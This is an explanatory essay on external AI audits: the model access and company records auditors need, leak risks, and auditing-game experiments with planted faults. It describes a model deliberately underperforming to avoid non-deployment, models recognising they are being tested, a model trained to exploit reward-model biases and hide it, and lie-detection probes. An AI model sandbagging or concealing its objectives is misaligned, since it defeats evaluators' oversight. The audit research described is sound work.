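# What AI auditors need to know beyond the model, and how to give them access safely

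## What AI auditors need to see and what developers fear will leak

An AI audit is a structured outside check of whether an AI system, or the company that makes it, meets stated standards or its own claims. The idea comes from fields such as accounting, where an independent firm examines a company's books for people who cannot see them. Companies also audit themselves, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that the public has little trust in internal audits, partly because companies rarely share the results. External auditors of AI include research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, commercial audit firms and academics. Here, "auditor" and "evaluator" both mean the outsider who does the work, and "developer" means the company that trains and runs the model. There is no agreed standard yet for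 what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko reported in September 2026 in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

Much of the work so far has been testing, in which an evaluator puts questions to a model and scores the answers. An audit can examine much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures some property of a system or company, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. The audits it describes do both, draw on non-public information, and cover the company's practices as well as its models.

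Auditors look at the whole company because a correct result about one part of it can still mislead. A developer usually runs many versions of its models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, and the evaluator may have tested only the best-behaved version. A relaxed filter or a new tool can also make last month's result obsolete, even if the model itself hasn't changed. And a developer may protect its public service well but store the model carelessly, so a thief could get the model without any of the protections the evaluator tested.

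Suppose an evaluator asks a model a few hundred questions whose answers would help someone make a chemical weapon, and the model fails. It may have failed because it never learned the chemistry, because it knows the answers but refuses to give them, because a separate filter blocked the exchange, because the evaluator prompted it badly, or because it got the answers wrong on purpose. Only the first explanation gives the developer much reason to think the model is safe to release, at least with respect to chemical weapons. Users find ways to talk models out of refusals, filters can fail, and someone will eventually write a better prompt.

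### Access to the model

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They also fine-tune models, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to teach them to refuse dangerous requests. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, but users often see only a summary of it or nothing.

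What an evaluator can learn about the failed chemistry test depends first on the kind of access to the model:

- With black-box access the evaluator can send inputs and read outputs, nothing more. Open refusals are easy to count this way. A wrong answer from ignorance and a wrong answer given on purpose look the same.
- Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities of output words, or limited fine-tuning. If the chemistry test is multiple choice, the probabilities show whether the right option came a close second or nowhere.
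- White-box access is full access to the weights, to the activations (the numbers the model computes while it handles an input) and to the gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result), with freedom to fine-tune. The evaluator can train the model on a handful of correct chemistry answers and see whether its score jumps by more than so few examples could have taught it.
- De facto white-box access lets the evaluator run any white-box test through an interface, while the weights stay on the developer's machines and the evaluator cannot copy them.

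Researchers define these categories differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, reserve fine-tuning for white-box and de facto white-box access. Charnock and colleagues classify reading the chain of thought as black-box access, but Brundage and colleagues' glossary lists it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also count querying old checkpoints and switching filters off as black-box access, though ordinary customers get far less than that. Readers therefore learn fairly little from the label on an audit report unless the report also lists what the evaluator could do.

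### The records behind a failed test

Contextual information covers how a developer built, tested, deployed and governed a system. Casper and colleagues proposed treating access to it as a separate category, which they called "outside-the-box" access. The weights don't include this information, so even an evaluator with complete white-box access has no list of what the developer removed from the training data and no copy of the developer's own test results.

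The table shows which records would help distinguish between the five explanations of the chemistry result. Most of these records appear in the lists of useful disclosures by Charnock and colleagues and by Brundage and colleagues. In the table, a "system prompt" is the developer's standing instructions to the model, and a "helpful-only" version is one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

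| Possible cause | Record to ask for | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Topics and websites excluded from the training data; estimates of how much dangerous material got past the data filters | The developer removed the relevant chemistry, and a helpful-only version fails too |
| Refusal | System prompt; safety-training documents; results from a helpful-only version | The helpful-only version answers the questions |
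| Filter | Deployment settings and filter logs for the hours of the test | Blocked requests in the log match the failed questions |
| Weak prompting | The developer's full internal test reports and transcripts, with prompts, tools and number of attempts | The developer's own testers got higher scores from the same model |
| Deliberate underperformance | Unedited chain of thought from the test | The model reasons about being under test, or about what a high score would lead to |

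Filters are sometimes easy to spot, but they can also affect a test score without the evaluator noticing. Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable line of models on general release, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to check each request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a blocked chemistry request may go to a less capable model, Opus 5, which answers instead. Anthropic's apps label the reply as Opus 5's. Evaluators, however, usually work through the programming interface, where a blocked request stops with a code unless the customer has set up the switch to another model. An evaluator who has set up the switch, but whose script doesn't record which model replied, could end up with a chemistry score that belongs partly to Opus 5.

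Filters can also change after a model is launched. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier then cut biology-related switches by about 85%. The same model could therefore score quite differently on the same biology questions before and after the August change.

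Developers also don't always tell users when a safeguard has acted. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier AI models, without switching models or making the limit visible to the user (quoted in Willison, 2026). Its chemistry safeguards were already visible then, and its help page now lists AI development among the topics that trigger a visible switch to another model. But for a while, an outsider testing Fable 5's skill at AI development could have measured a deliberately weakened model without any sign of it in the output. Only Anthropic's record of its deployment settings would have shown whether the model had been weakened.

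Weak prompting is harder to rule out because it depends on the evaluator's own work. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or rerun failed tests. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Evaluators can check their results against the developer's own if they receive full reports, but they can check much less if they receive only an assurance that the results agree. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is reassuring only to someone who trusts both OpenAI's tests and its interpretation of them.

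The records are least dependable when the explanation is deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. A model's chain of thought can reveal it. In an experiment described in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that they would not deploy it if it got more than half its answers right. The model did worse than it had without the warning and wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to underperform. Outsiders need the developer's help to read such text, since Anthropic, for example, blocks requests that try to extract the reasoning of its Fable models. A chain of thought that shows no sign of sandbagging is also weak evidence that there was none. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit lab Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they recognised who was questioning them, but that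 this is no longer visible in newer models. Even testers with access to model internals could not reliably tell underperforming models from harmless ones in a contest that Taylor, Black and colleagues organised and described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025).

If the evaluator establishes that a filter was the cause, an audit of the company would then ask who at the developer knew this, whether they reported the result as a lack of ability, and whether the internal version of the model runs without the filter. The answers are in decision logs, incident reports, minutes and staff members' memories. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". Embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer with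 employee-like access, are one way to provide this.

### What can leak, and who is harmed

Developers have reason to guard nearly everything in the table. But a leak would sometimes harm others rather than the developer, which matters when judging a refusal to share.

The most serious leak would be of the model's weights. A thief could run the model without filters or monitoring, which would expose the public to misuse, and the developer would lose an expensive asset. Withholding the weight files is not a complete defence. Casper and colleagues point out that sharing a small subset of the weights carries little risk, but that an evaluator might be able to reconstruct the rest from certain products of weights and activations.

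Trade secrets include a model's architecture, its training methods and the way its training data was put together. Even grey-box access can expose some of these, because an evaluator can infer details of a model's size and design from its output probabilities. Such a leak would harm the developer and its investors, and would probably benefit rivals.

Know-how is harder to protect. An evaluator who works for several developers may pass on what worked at one of them to another without copying any files. The developer bears that loss too, but auditors may not be the main source of it. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies constantly recruit from each other. Some of this sharing is desirable, and Brundage and colleagues count auditors' ability to carry good safety practices from one company to the next as a benefit of auditing. But an auditor who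 knows a company's safety practices may also know its training techniques.

The audit itself produces hazardous findings. If the helpful-only model passes the chemistry test, its transcripts may contain usable instructions, and a leak would endanger people with no connection to the developer. A dishonest evaluator could also use the helpful-only model directly, for example to help with a cyberattack.

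Leaked details of safeguards are also dangerous, because knowing the thresholds at which a chemistry filter acts, or having a collection of prompts that got past it, would give an attacker a head start. The public would bear most of the risk, and the developer would have to rebuild the safeguard.

Personal data may turn up in training sets, system logs and user complaints. An auditor who reads or loses it harms the people whose messages or details it contains, and nobody will have asked them about the audit. A developer that mishandles such data also faces legal trouble. The literature on auditor access gives the people harmed little attention, though Brundage and colleagues mention in a footnote that privacy law limits access to some datasets.

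Charnock and colleagues also cite the risk of reputational damage if concerning behaviour becomes public. This risk deserves less sympathy than the others, since finding such behaviour is a large part of an audit's purpose.

At least one leak through an outside contractor has been reported. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its skill at cyberattacks. One of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), and the group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at another company,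 Mercor, to find the model. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, and this required only the ability to send inputs and read outputs, the narrowest access any evaluator gets.

Developers can protect against such losses with technical, physical and legal safeguards. Technical safeguards use software or hardware to limit what an evaluator can do or take away. For example, an interface can run the chemistry test on the developer's servers and return only the results. Physical safeguards control who can see material and where. A developer might keep the test transcripts in a room on its premises, where evaluators can read them but not remove them. Legal safeguards impose duties on evaluators and penalties for misuse, most commonly through a non-disclosure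 agreement that the evaluator signs before seeing anything.

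## The 2024 proposal for contextual information and three kinds of safeguard

In 2024 Casper and colleagues made an early case for giving auditors contextual information as well as access to a model's internals. They proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards to limit leaks. Most of the 21 authors worked at universities, but three were at Apollo Research, which audits models and would benefit from wider access.

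Casper and colleagues were reacting to the state of audits in January 2024. Developers mostly tested their own models and published what they chose. A few had invited outside auditors, who had only black-box access as far as the public knew. These auditors got little background beyond model cards, the short summaries that developers publish alongside their models. Casper and colleagues feared that regulators would come to accept this as normal. Practice has since changed considerably, and some evaluators now read internal records or work in developers' offices.

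The paper gives three general reasons for sharing contextual information with auditors. It helps them design better tests, gives them clues about where problems may lie, and lets them trace a fault to its source. Auditors still need access to the model, because they can't test it with documents alone.

### What each kind of information adds

An auditor who knows the training method can look for shortcuts. For example, developers often train models on the judgments of paid human raters. If the raters came from an unrepresentative group, the auditor has reason to test for that group's biases, while someone with access only to the model would have to guess what they were. If a developer says it has fixed a flaw, an auditor who has the fine-tuning examples and the weights from before and after can also check whether the fix works on anything besides those examples.

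Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give an example from social media. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts in Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public heard about it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider reading the feed might have noticed a lot of angry posts, but could have asked the company to justify the formula only after seeing it.

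Code and hyperparameters mostly save auditors time. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses before training, such as how strongly each example changes the weights. Finding good settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months, and the developer has already done it. Poor settings can also mislead an evaluator who has full white-box access. In the chemistry test, such an evaluator might fail to bring out knowledge that the model has, and conclude that the model lacks it.

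Documentation can show why a developer chose one design over another, which matters when judging whether the company acted responsibly. Casper and colleagues also expect developers to take fewer risks if they must explain their choices to auditors. That is plausible, but developers write the documentation themselves and may write it more guardedly if they expect an auditor to read it.

Deployment details cover who uses a system, what they use it for, and which filters and tools it runs with. An auditor needs them to judge effects on society, because the same rate of wrong medical answers matters more in a product for hospitals than in one for writing poems. They also let the auditor examine a filter separately from the model.

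Internal test results help an auditor choose tests that the developer hasn't run, which makes good use of a short audit. But an auditor who runs only new tests is trusting the developer's existing results, so it seems wise to repeat at least a few of the developer's tests. The results also show what the developer knew about a problem, and later records may show what it did next.

Help from staff is the least obvious item. The paper treats it in an appendix as a form of contextual access, because engineers know things about their models that nobody has written down. They can help auditors fine-tune a model, build realistic test cases, and connect the model to outside tools that make it more capable. The best evidence comes from Anthropic. After an early audit by METR, it wrote that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. Anthropic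 explained that most expertise in getting models to perform near their limits sat inside AI companies.

But a developer who helps to design the audit can also steer it. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers should answer specific requests in good faith, and leave open how a law might require this. The auditor then decides what to ask for, which doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know what to ask, as seems to have been the case with METR.

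### What auditors found in open training data

The paper's strongest evidence is about training data and comes from audits of datasets published by LAION, a non-profit research organisation. These datasets pair links to images on the web with captions, and many developers have used them to train image models.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined LAION-400M, which held 413,871,335 pairs of images and captions. They first tried LAION's search page, where innocent words such as "Latina" and "aunty" brought up pornography, some of it depicting rape. The page used an AI model to match words to images, so the fault could have been in the search rather than the data. To check, they downloaded the captions and web addresses and searched the text directly. The word "Desi", used of South Asian people and culture, appeared in 34,516 captions, and 34.1% of those entries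 also contained a term from a short list of sexual words. The share was 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "nun". LAION had estimated that under 1% of the dataset was unsuitable for viewing at work.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages are rough. Their list of sexual words included "hot", which a plain text search would also find inside "photo" and "hotel", so the true figures may be much lower. Still, LAION's automatic label had marked only 164 of the 11,782 suspect "Desi" entries as unsafe, and the searches had already found many explicit images. An auditor with access only to a model trained on this data might have noticed that it sexualised some groups of women, but would have had to guess why.

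Birhane and four colleagues later compared LAION-400M with a dataset of about two billion pairs in *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023). They ran a hate-detection model over samples of captions, 3.2 million from the smaller dataset and 12 million from the larger, according to the summary in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025). Hateful text was more common in the larger dataset. Collecting more data apparently increased the proportion of bad material, though developers might have hoped it would dilute it.

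The most serious findings concern LAION-5B, a set of 5.8 billion pairs. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on parts of it. People have used image generators to make sexual images of children, and a model could learn to do this in at least two ways: from real abuse images in its training data, or by combining adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children. Because a model's outputs don't show which, Thiel (2023) examined the dataset in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, then used similarity searches and classifiers to look for more. He found many hundreds of known images, plus new candidates that outside organisations later verified.

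LAION (2024) withdrew the dataset and checked it against about 16 million fingerprints from two child-protection organisations and others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel's report had counted as confirmed or likely abuse material. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and says it refutes claims that there were many thousands. But the bound covers only images already known to the organisations that supplied the fingerprints, so new or unreported material could add to it. LAION also concluded that the best available filters were not reliable enough by themselves to keep such material out.

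Thiel had traced part of the problem to the training data, so he could also propose remedies there. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted anyone with a training set built from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, and wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. Filtering the generator's outputs would have left the same data available for training the next model.

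The images' effect on any particular model is harder to determine. A Stability AI spokesperson said the company had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). An outsider can't check this with the public dataset alone and would need the filtered copy that Stability AI used, or at least the records of its filter. Even a confirmed abuse image in that copy would not show how much the model had learned from it.

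404 Media found chat messages showing that LAION's leaders knew abuse material might end up in their datasets, which raises questions about the decision to publish this one. Journalists could read the messages because LAION held its discussions in the open. At a private company, an auditor would need access to internal messages to learn the same thing.

Unusually, LAION had made its data public, so none of these audits needed a developer to grant access. They are good evidence of what auditors can find in training data, but they don't show that a company can share private data safely. Thiel's method suggests one way a company might do so. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse images, because they compared image fingerprints and had a Canadian child-protection centre confirm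 the matches where possible. A developer could run a similar comparison on a private dataset and give the auditor only the matches, at least when the auditor is looking for something already on a list.

LAION also complained that it learned of Thiel's findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, while the dataset was still online. It argues that researchers should warn the organisation first so that it can remove harmful material before others go looking for it. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement might cause the opposite problem by telling only the developer.

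### How the paper would prevent leaks

On the technical side, Casper and colleagues propose de facto white-box access through an interface. In one version, the auditor develops a test on a complete dummy model and dataset, and the developer's system then runs it on the real ones. They acknowledge that nobody had yet built an interface both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit. Since some harmless-looking requests could expose the weights, they also want a procedure in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else decides, though they don't specify who.

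As a physical safeguard, the paper proposes that auditors who need unrestricted access work in a secure room at the developer's offices, citing nuclear inspection as a precedent. Auditors could work faster and more freely there than through an interface. The legal safeguards, which come largely from financial auditing, are confidentiality clauses, written terms for each audit, and rules against conflicts of interest.

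The technical proposals mainly aim to protect the model and do less to protect contextual information. Dummy data would help protect datasets, and a secure room would help protect documents. The developer has to rely on contracts and the evaluator's character to protect know-how.

Casper and colleagues claim that with such measures auditors could pose about as little risk of leaks as a developer's own employees. They give no leak rates for either group, so the claim rests on comparison. The comparison has some merit, because a large developer has far more employees than auditors, many of them stay for years, and rivals constantly try to hire them. An auditing organisation also has a strong reason to be careful, since it could lose every client after a single leak.

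But auditors add to the number of people with access. If each auditor is as risky as an employee, admitting ten auditors adds as much risk as hiring ten more people. That is a small increase for a company with thousands of staff, though a larger one if only a handful of them could previously see the material.

More seriously, the paper itself says it is unclear whether, without outside legal structures, labs could get visiting auditors to follow protective rules as reliably as their own staff do. A lab can withhold a promotion from an employee, monitor their work laptop or dismiss them. It has less control over an auditor, who has a different employer, probably uses other equipment some of the time, and may soon work for a competitor. The Claude Mythos leak suggests that a developer has to worry about an evaluation contractor's security as well as the evaluator's honesty.

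The claim looks reasonable for weights, as long as they stay on the developer's machines and the interface works as intended. It is much weaker for know-how, because there the paper relies on laws and professional penalties that financial auditors already faced in 2024 but AI auditors mostly did not.

### The case for testing from outside

Some critics oppose giving auditors much of this information, even if leaks were unlikely. In 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google told lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance "than direct access to source code", such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

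Google had a point about code. Code determines what ordinary software does, but a large AI model's code mostly describes how to train and run it, and the model's behaviour depends on its weights. Someone who wants to know whether a hiring system rejects women more often than men will learn more from sending it ten thousand applications than from reading its code. The code is also valuable to competitors, so disclosing it could do the developer great harm while giving the auditor little useful information.

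Other companies and trade groups have made related arguments. ZPP's *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021) called a duty to reveal source code to market regulators disproportionate as drafted, and DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package AI* (2025) asked the EU to remove the Act's source-code provisions. More recently BSA, a software trade group, objected to giving EU regulators model weights. It argues that regulators can't sensibly require developers to guard weights closely and also demand copies, and that countries with weaker security or hostile interests would soon ask for the same. This is a good argument against handing over weights, but a much weaker one against letting an evaluator use them on the developer's premises.

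Oxford Law Blogs (2025) answers the trade-secret objection by distinguishing publication from confidential disclosure to an authority. A regulator with a legal duty of secrecy can examine a trade secret without making it public. Private evaluators don't automatically have such a duty, so a contract or statute has to impose one.

Google's comparison also leaves out most of what auditors want. It covers source code and performance but not training data, incident records or the developer's own test results, and it doesn't explain how input and output tests would reveal why a model failed. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors read code in addition to testing the system.

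Cen and Alur make a more careful case for black-box access, which they regard as the minimum for a meaningful audit. Their main reason is that other kinds of access give only indirect evidence about the system people will use. Training data can suggest a bias, for instance if it contains few examples of some group, but developers can train very different models on the same data. Knowing the training procedure lets an auditor question the developer's choices, as in the Facebook case, but the same procedure could also produce many models. Cen and Alur also discuss the "model skeleton", which is the model's structure without the learned weights. When X, formerly Twitter, released the skeleton of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that about half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user didn't follow, but they could not tell how the system would treat a particular post.

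Only the trained model gives direct evidence of its own behaviour, and black-box access is the least intrusive way to get it. This access is also cheap, and auditors can use the same test on different models and for situations that haven't yet arisen. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a yearly audit of how often a tool selects people of each sex and race. Cen and Alur doubt that auditors need more than black-box access to the model for this, provided they have suitable data on applicants.

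The 2024 proposal goes too far in claiming that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. That may be true of a simple hiring score, but it is not true of a general-purpose model that can recognise a test, or of one with filters that change from week to week. The proposal's own list of open problems includes making sure that evidence from an audit reflects the deployed system.

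They don't claim that black-box access is always enough, either. It can't reveal a developer's intentions, which much of US law takes into account, or whether the developer followed good practice. To decide how much more an auditor needs, they treat an audit as a statistical test. Let *f* be the system and let *g*(*f*) measure how far it breaks a rule, so that the system complies when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. A rule about worst-case harm could look like this:

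*g*(*f*) = max ℓ(*f*(*x*), *x*) − η, taken over all inputs *x* in a set *S*

Here ℓ is the harm done by the system's answer to *x*, and η is the most harm the rule allows. In the chemistry test, *S* would contain every way of asking for help with a weapon. One sufficiently dangerous answer proves that the model breaks the rule, but even a thousand harmless answers don't prove that it complies, because the most harmful answer may be to a question nobody asked. To conclude that the model complies, the auditor has to assume something about its answers to those questions, and contextual information can strengthen or weaken the grounds for that assumption. For example, records showing that the developer removed the relevant chemistry from the training data would support the assumption that those answers are harmless too.

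The auditor must also decide whether to presume that the system complies until the evidence shows otherwise. Under that presumption, the developer has little reason to volunteer anything, since more evidence can only hurt it. Cen and Alur point out that the presumption can be reversed, so that the developer has to supply enough evidence to show compliance. A finite set of test answers alone could not show compliance with a worst-case rule, so the developer would need to open some of its records or give the auditor deeper access to the model.

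## Experiments on how much extra access improves an audit

Researchers can test how much a given kind of access helps by planting a fault in a model and seeing which auditors find it. In these experiments, called auditing games, a red team trains the fault into the model, and blue teams investigate without knowing what it is. The researchers can then check the blue teams' findings against the planted fault. A real audit has no list of known faults to check against, so an auditor who finds none can't rule out having missed one.

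### The hidden-objective game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The fault they planted comes from a common training method in which a second model, called a reward model, scores the language model's answers roughly as a human rater would. Reward models are biased in that they score some kinds of answer higher than people would. The red team trained a language model to exploit such biases, and then not to reveal that it was doing so. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the blue teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools (which turn a model's activations into something a person can read) and analysis of the training data.

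*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blue teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model through its API.

This result fits the 2024 argument for wider access, but it doesn't show which kind of access mattered. The successful teams had both weights and data, and the unsuccessful team had neither, so the success could have come from the weights alone, the data alone, or only from having both together. Separating these explanations would take at least two more groups, one with only weights and one with only data. It would also take more teams, because a result from four teams could easily be due to chance. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without access.

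Later accounts credit the success to different kinds of access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* attributes it largely to samples of the training data, while Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite the game as evidence about access to weights and data together.

Human teams can't settle the question by playing again, because they know the answer after one game, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's researchers had agents play the same game repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it 13% of the time, and that the rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Both the interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. In one example, an interpretability tool led the agent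 to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by checking.

So both kinds of access probably helped. But Anthropic also developed its agent on this game, which may have inflated the results. And the agent sometimes lost track during long investigations in ways a person wouldn't, so the tools that helped it most may not be the ones that would help a human auditor most.

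The game may also exaggerate what training data can reveal. Sheshadri and colleagues say it inspired one of their own methods, which is to train a model on documents that describe its flaw. An auditor who can search these documents may find the flaw stated outright. When a model picks up a flaw by accident, its training data is unlikely to contain such a document.

### Varying access, data and compute together

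Goyal, Cen and Ho studied more systematically how much an auditor gains from going beyond black-box access, and whether more queries or more computing power would help as much.

The auditor in these experiments is a small neural network, called a probe, which the researchers train to do one audit task. They vary three resources:

- Access, written ℓ, starts with the model's output. The next level adds the raw score or word probabilities behind the output, and further levels add the activations of hidden layers, which are the model's intermediate stages of calculation, starting with the one nearest the output.
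- Data, *n*, is the number of queries or transcripts.
- Compute, *p*, is the size of the probe, counted in parameters (its weights).

For every combination, they train probes and record the performance of the best design as *P*(ℓ, *n*, *p*). They run each combination 64 times with different random choices. A level curve joins all the combinations with the same *P*, like a contour line on a map. Where the curve slopes, an auditor can make up for having less of one resource with more of another. Where it runs parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource does not improve performance.

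The table shows part of the grid for lie detection, with scores for the largest probe averaged over four language models. Each score is an AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 560 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text only | 0.698 | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
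| Plus word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.847 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| Plus one hidden layer | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.978 | **0.981** |
| Plus two hidden layers | 0.934 | 0.971 | **0.981** | 0.984 |
| Plus five hidden layers | 0.942 | **0.981** | 0.991 | 0.993 |

In the three bold cells, an auditor scores 0.981 with one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, two layers and 1,800, or five layers and 560. A developer that refuses to open more than one layer can therefore offer more transcripts instead without lowering the auditor's score. But no cell in the top two rows reaches 0.981. Even with 3,000 transcripts, an auditor with no access to hidden layers scores 0.904, less than an auditor with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts.

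The probe learns from labels, so the transcripts must be labelled as lies or honest replies. Goyal and colleagues had a labelled dataset, but a real auditor may have no reliable way to produce the labels, so extra transcripts may be a poorer substitute for access than the table suggests.

### Fairness, manipulation and lies

The first of the three tasks is a traditional fairness audit. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data. Each makes a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers, one of which marks a person's group, *A*. The probe has to estimate the fairness gap, which is the difference between the average predictions for the two groups:

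Δ = | E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 0] |

Extra access made little difference here. Opening the classifier all the way to its first layer reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and going from 4 queries to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 with reasonably large probes. With 100 queries and a large probe, an auditor was quite accurate with only black-box access. This makes sense because the fairness gap is defined by the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. The result also supports Cen and Alur's view that black-box access is enough for New York City's yearly audits of hiring tools.

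In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the prediction flips but the model's confidence stays about the same. The probe has to detect these false responses. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task.

With only the prediction, the probe scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. The raw score added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and larger probes rarely helped, so more queries or a larger probe could not replace access. Even with every layer open, the average score was only about 0.69. That average includes runs with a single query per classifier, but a good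 deal of the cheating could still get past an auditor who sees everything inside the model.

The auditor also needed less access when the developer cheated less carefully. In a side experiment, the developer picked the nearest input with the opposite prediction. Such inputs tend to be borderline cases, and the raw score alone caught nearly all of them. But an auditor doesn't know in advance how carefully a developer will cheat.

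The simulated developer passed on the real activations for the substituted input, but a developer willing to fake an answer might fake the activations too. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking activations is harder, because many layers would have to agree with each other, but that the auditor would need a more sophisticated probe and many samples to detect it. This matters for de facto white-box access, where the developer runs the interface. With a trustworthy log of the inputs the model had processed, the auditor could see the substitution directly, but the study doesn't provide one.

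The third task is the closest to auditing a modern AI system. It uses four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each model judged simple statements, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city, and was sometimes told to answer truthfully and sometimes to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

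The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 transcripts to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers but only 0.06 with them. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did about as well as the best probes in almost every case.

The averages don't show how much the results differed between models. With only the reply text, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access raised the score by 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could make up for missing hidden layers. A regulator that set an access requirement after testing only Gemma would probably require too little access to Mistral.

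Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. In one, the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had announced harmful intentions. In another, it changed the answer it would normally give because the user had announced such intentions. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the deliberately changed answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, and access to hidden layers gave slightly worse results than access to word probabilities alone. More transcripts also lowered scores on average once the probes could read hidden layers.

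The researchers suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie, since the activations reflect everything the model has read, including its instructions. If so, some of the benefit credited to the first hidden layer came from recovering an instruction that the auditor hadn't been shown but could have read directly in the system prompt. Deployment records might then be a less demanding substitute for some white-box access, though the study didn't test this.

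The study has other limits. Two of the three tasks use tiny classifiers, and the reported contours take the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how well every combination performs. "Compute" means only the size of the probe, so the results don't show how much an auditor would gain from fine-tuning the model or running hundreds of AI agents against it. Another method might also do better with the same resources. The finding most likely to hold up is that the value of access depends heavily on the question, so a law that grants every auditor the same access will give some more than they need and others too little to do the job.

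### Later auditing games

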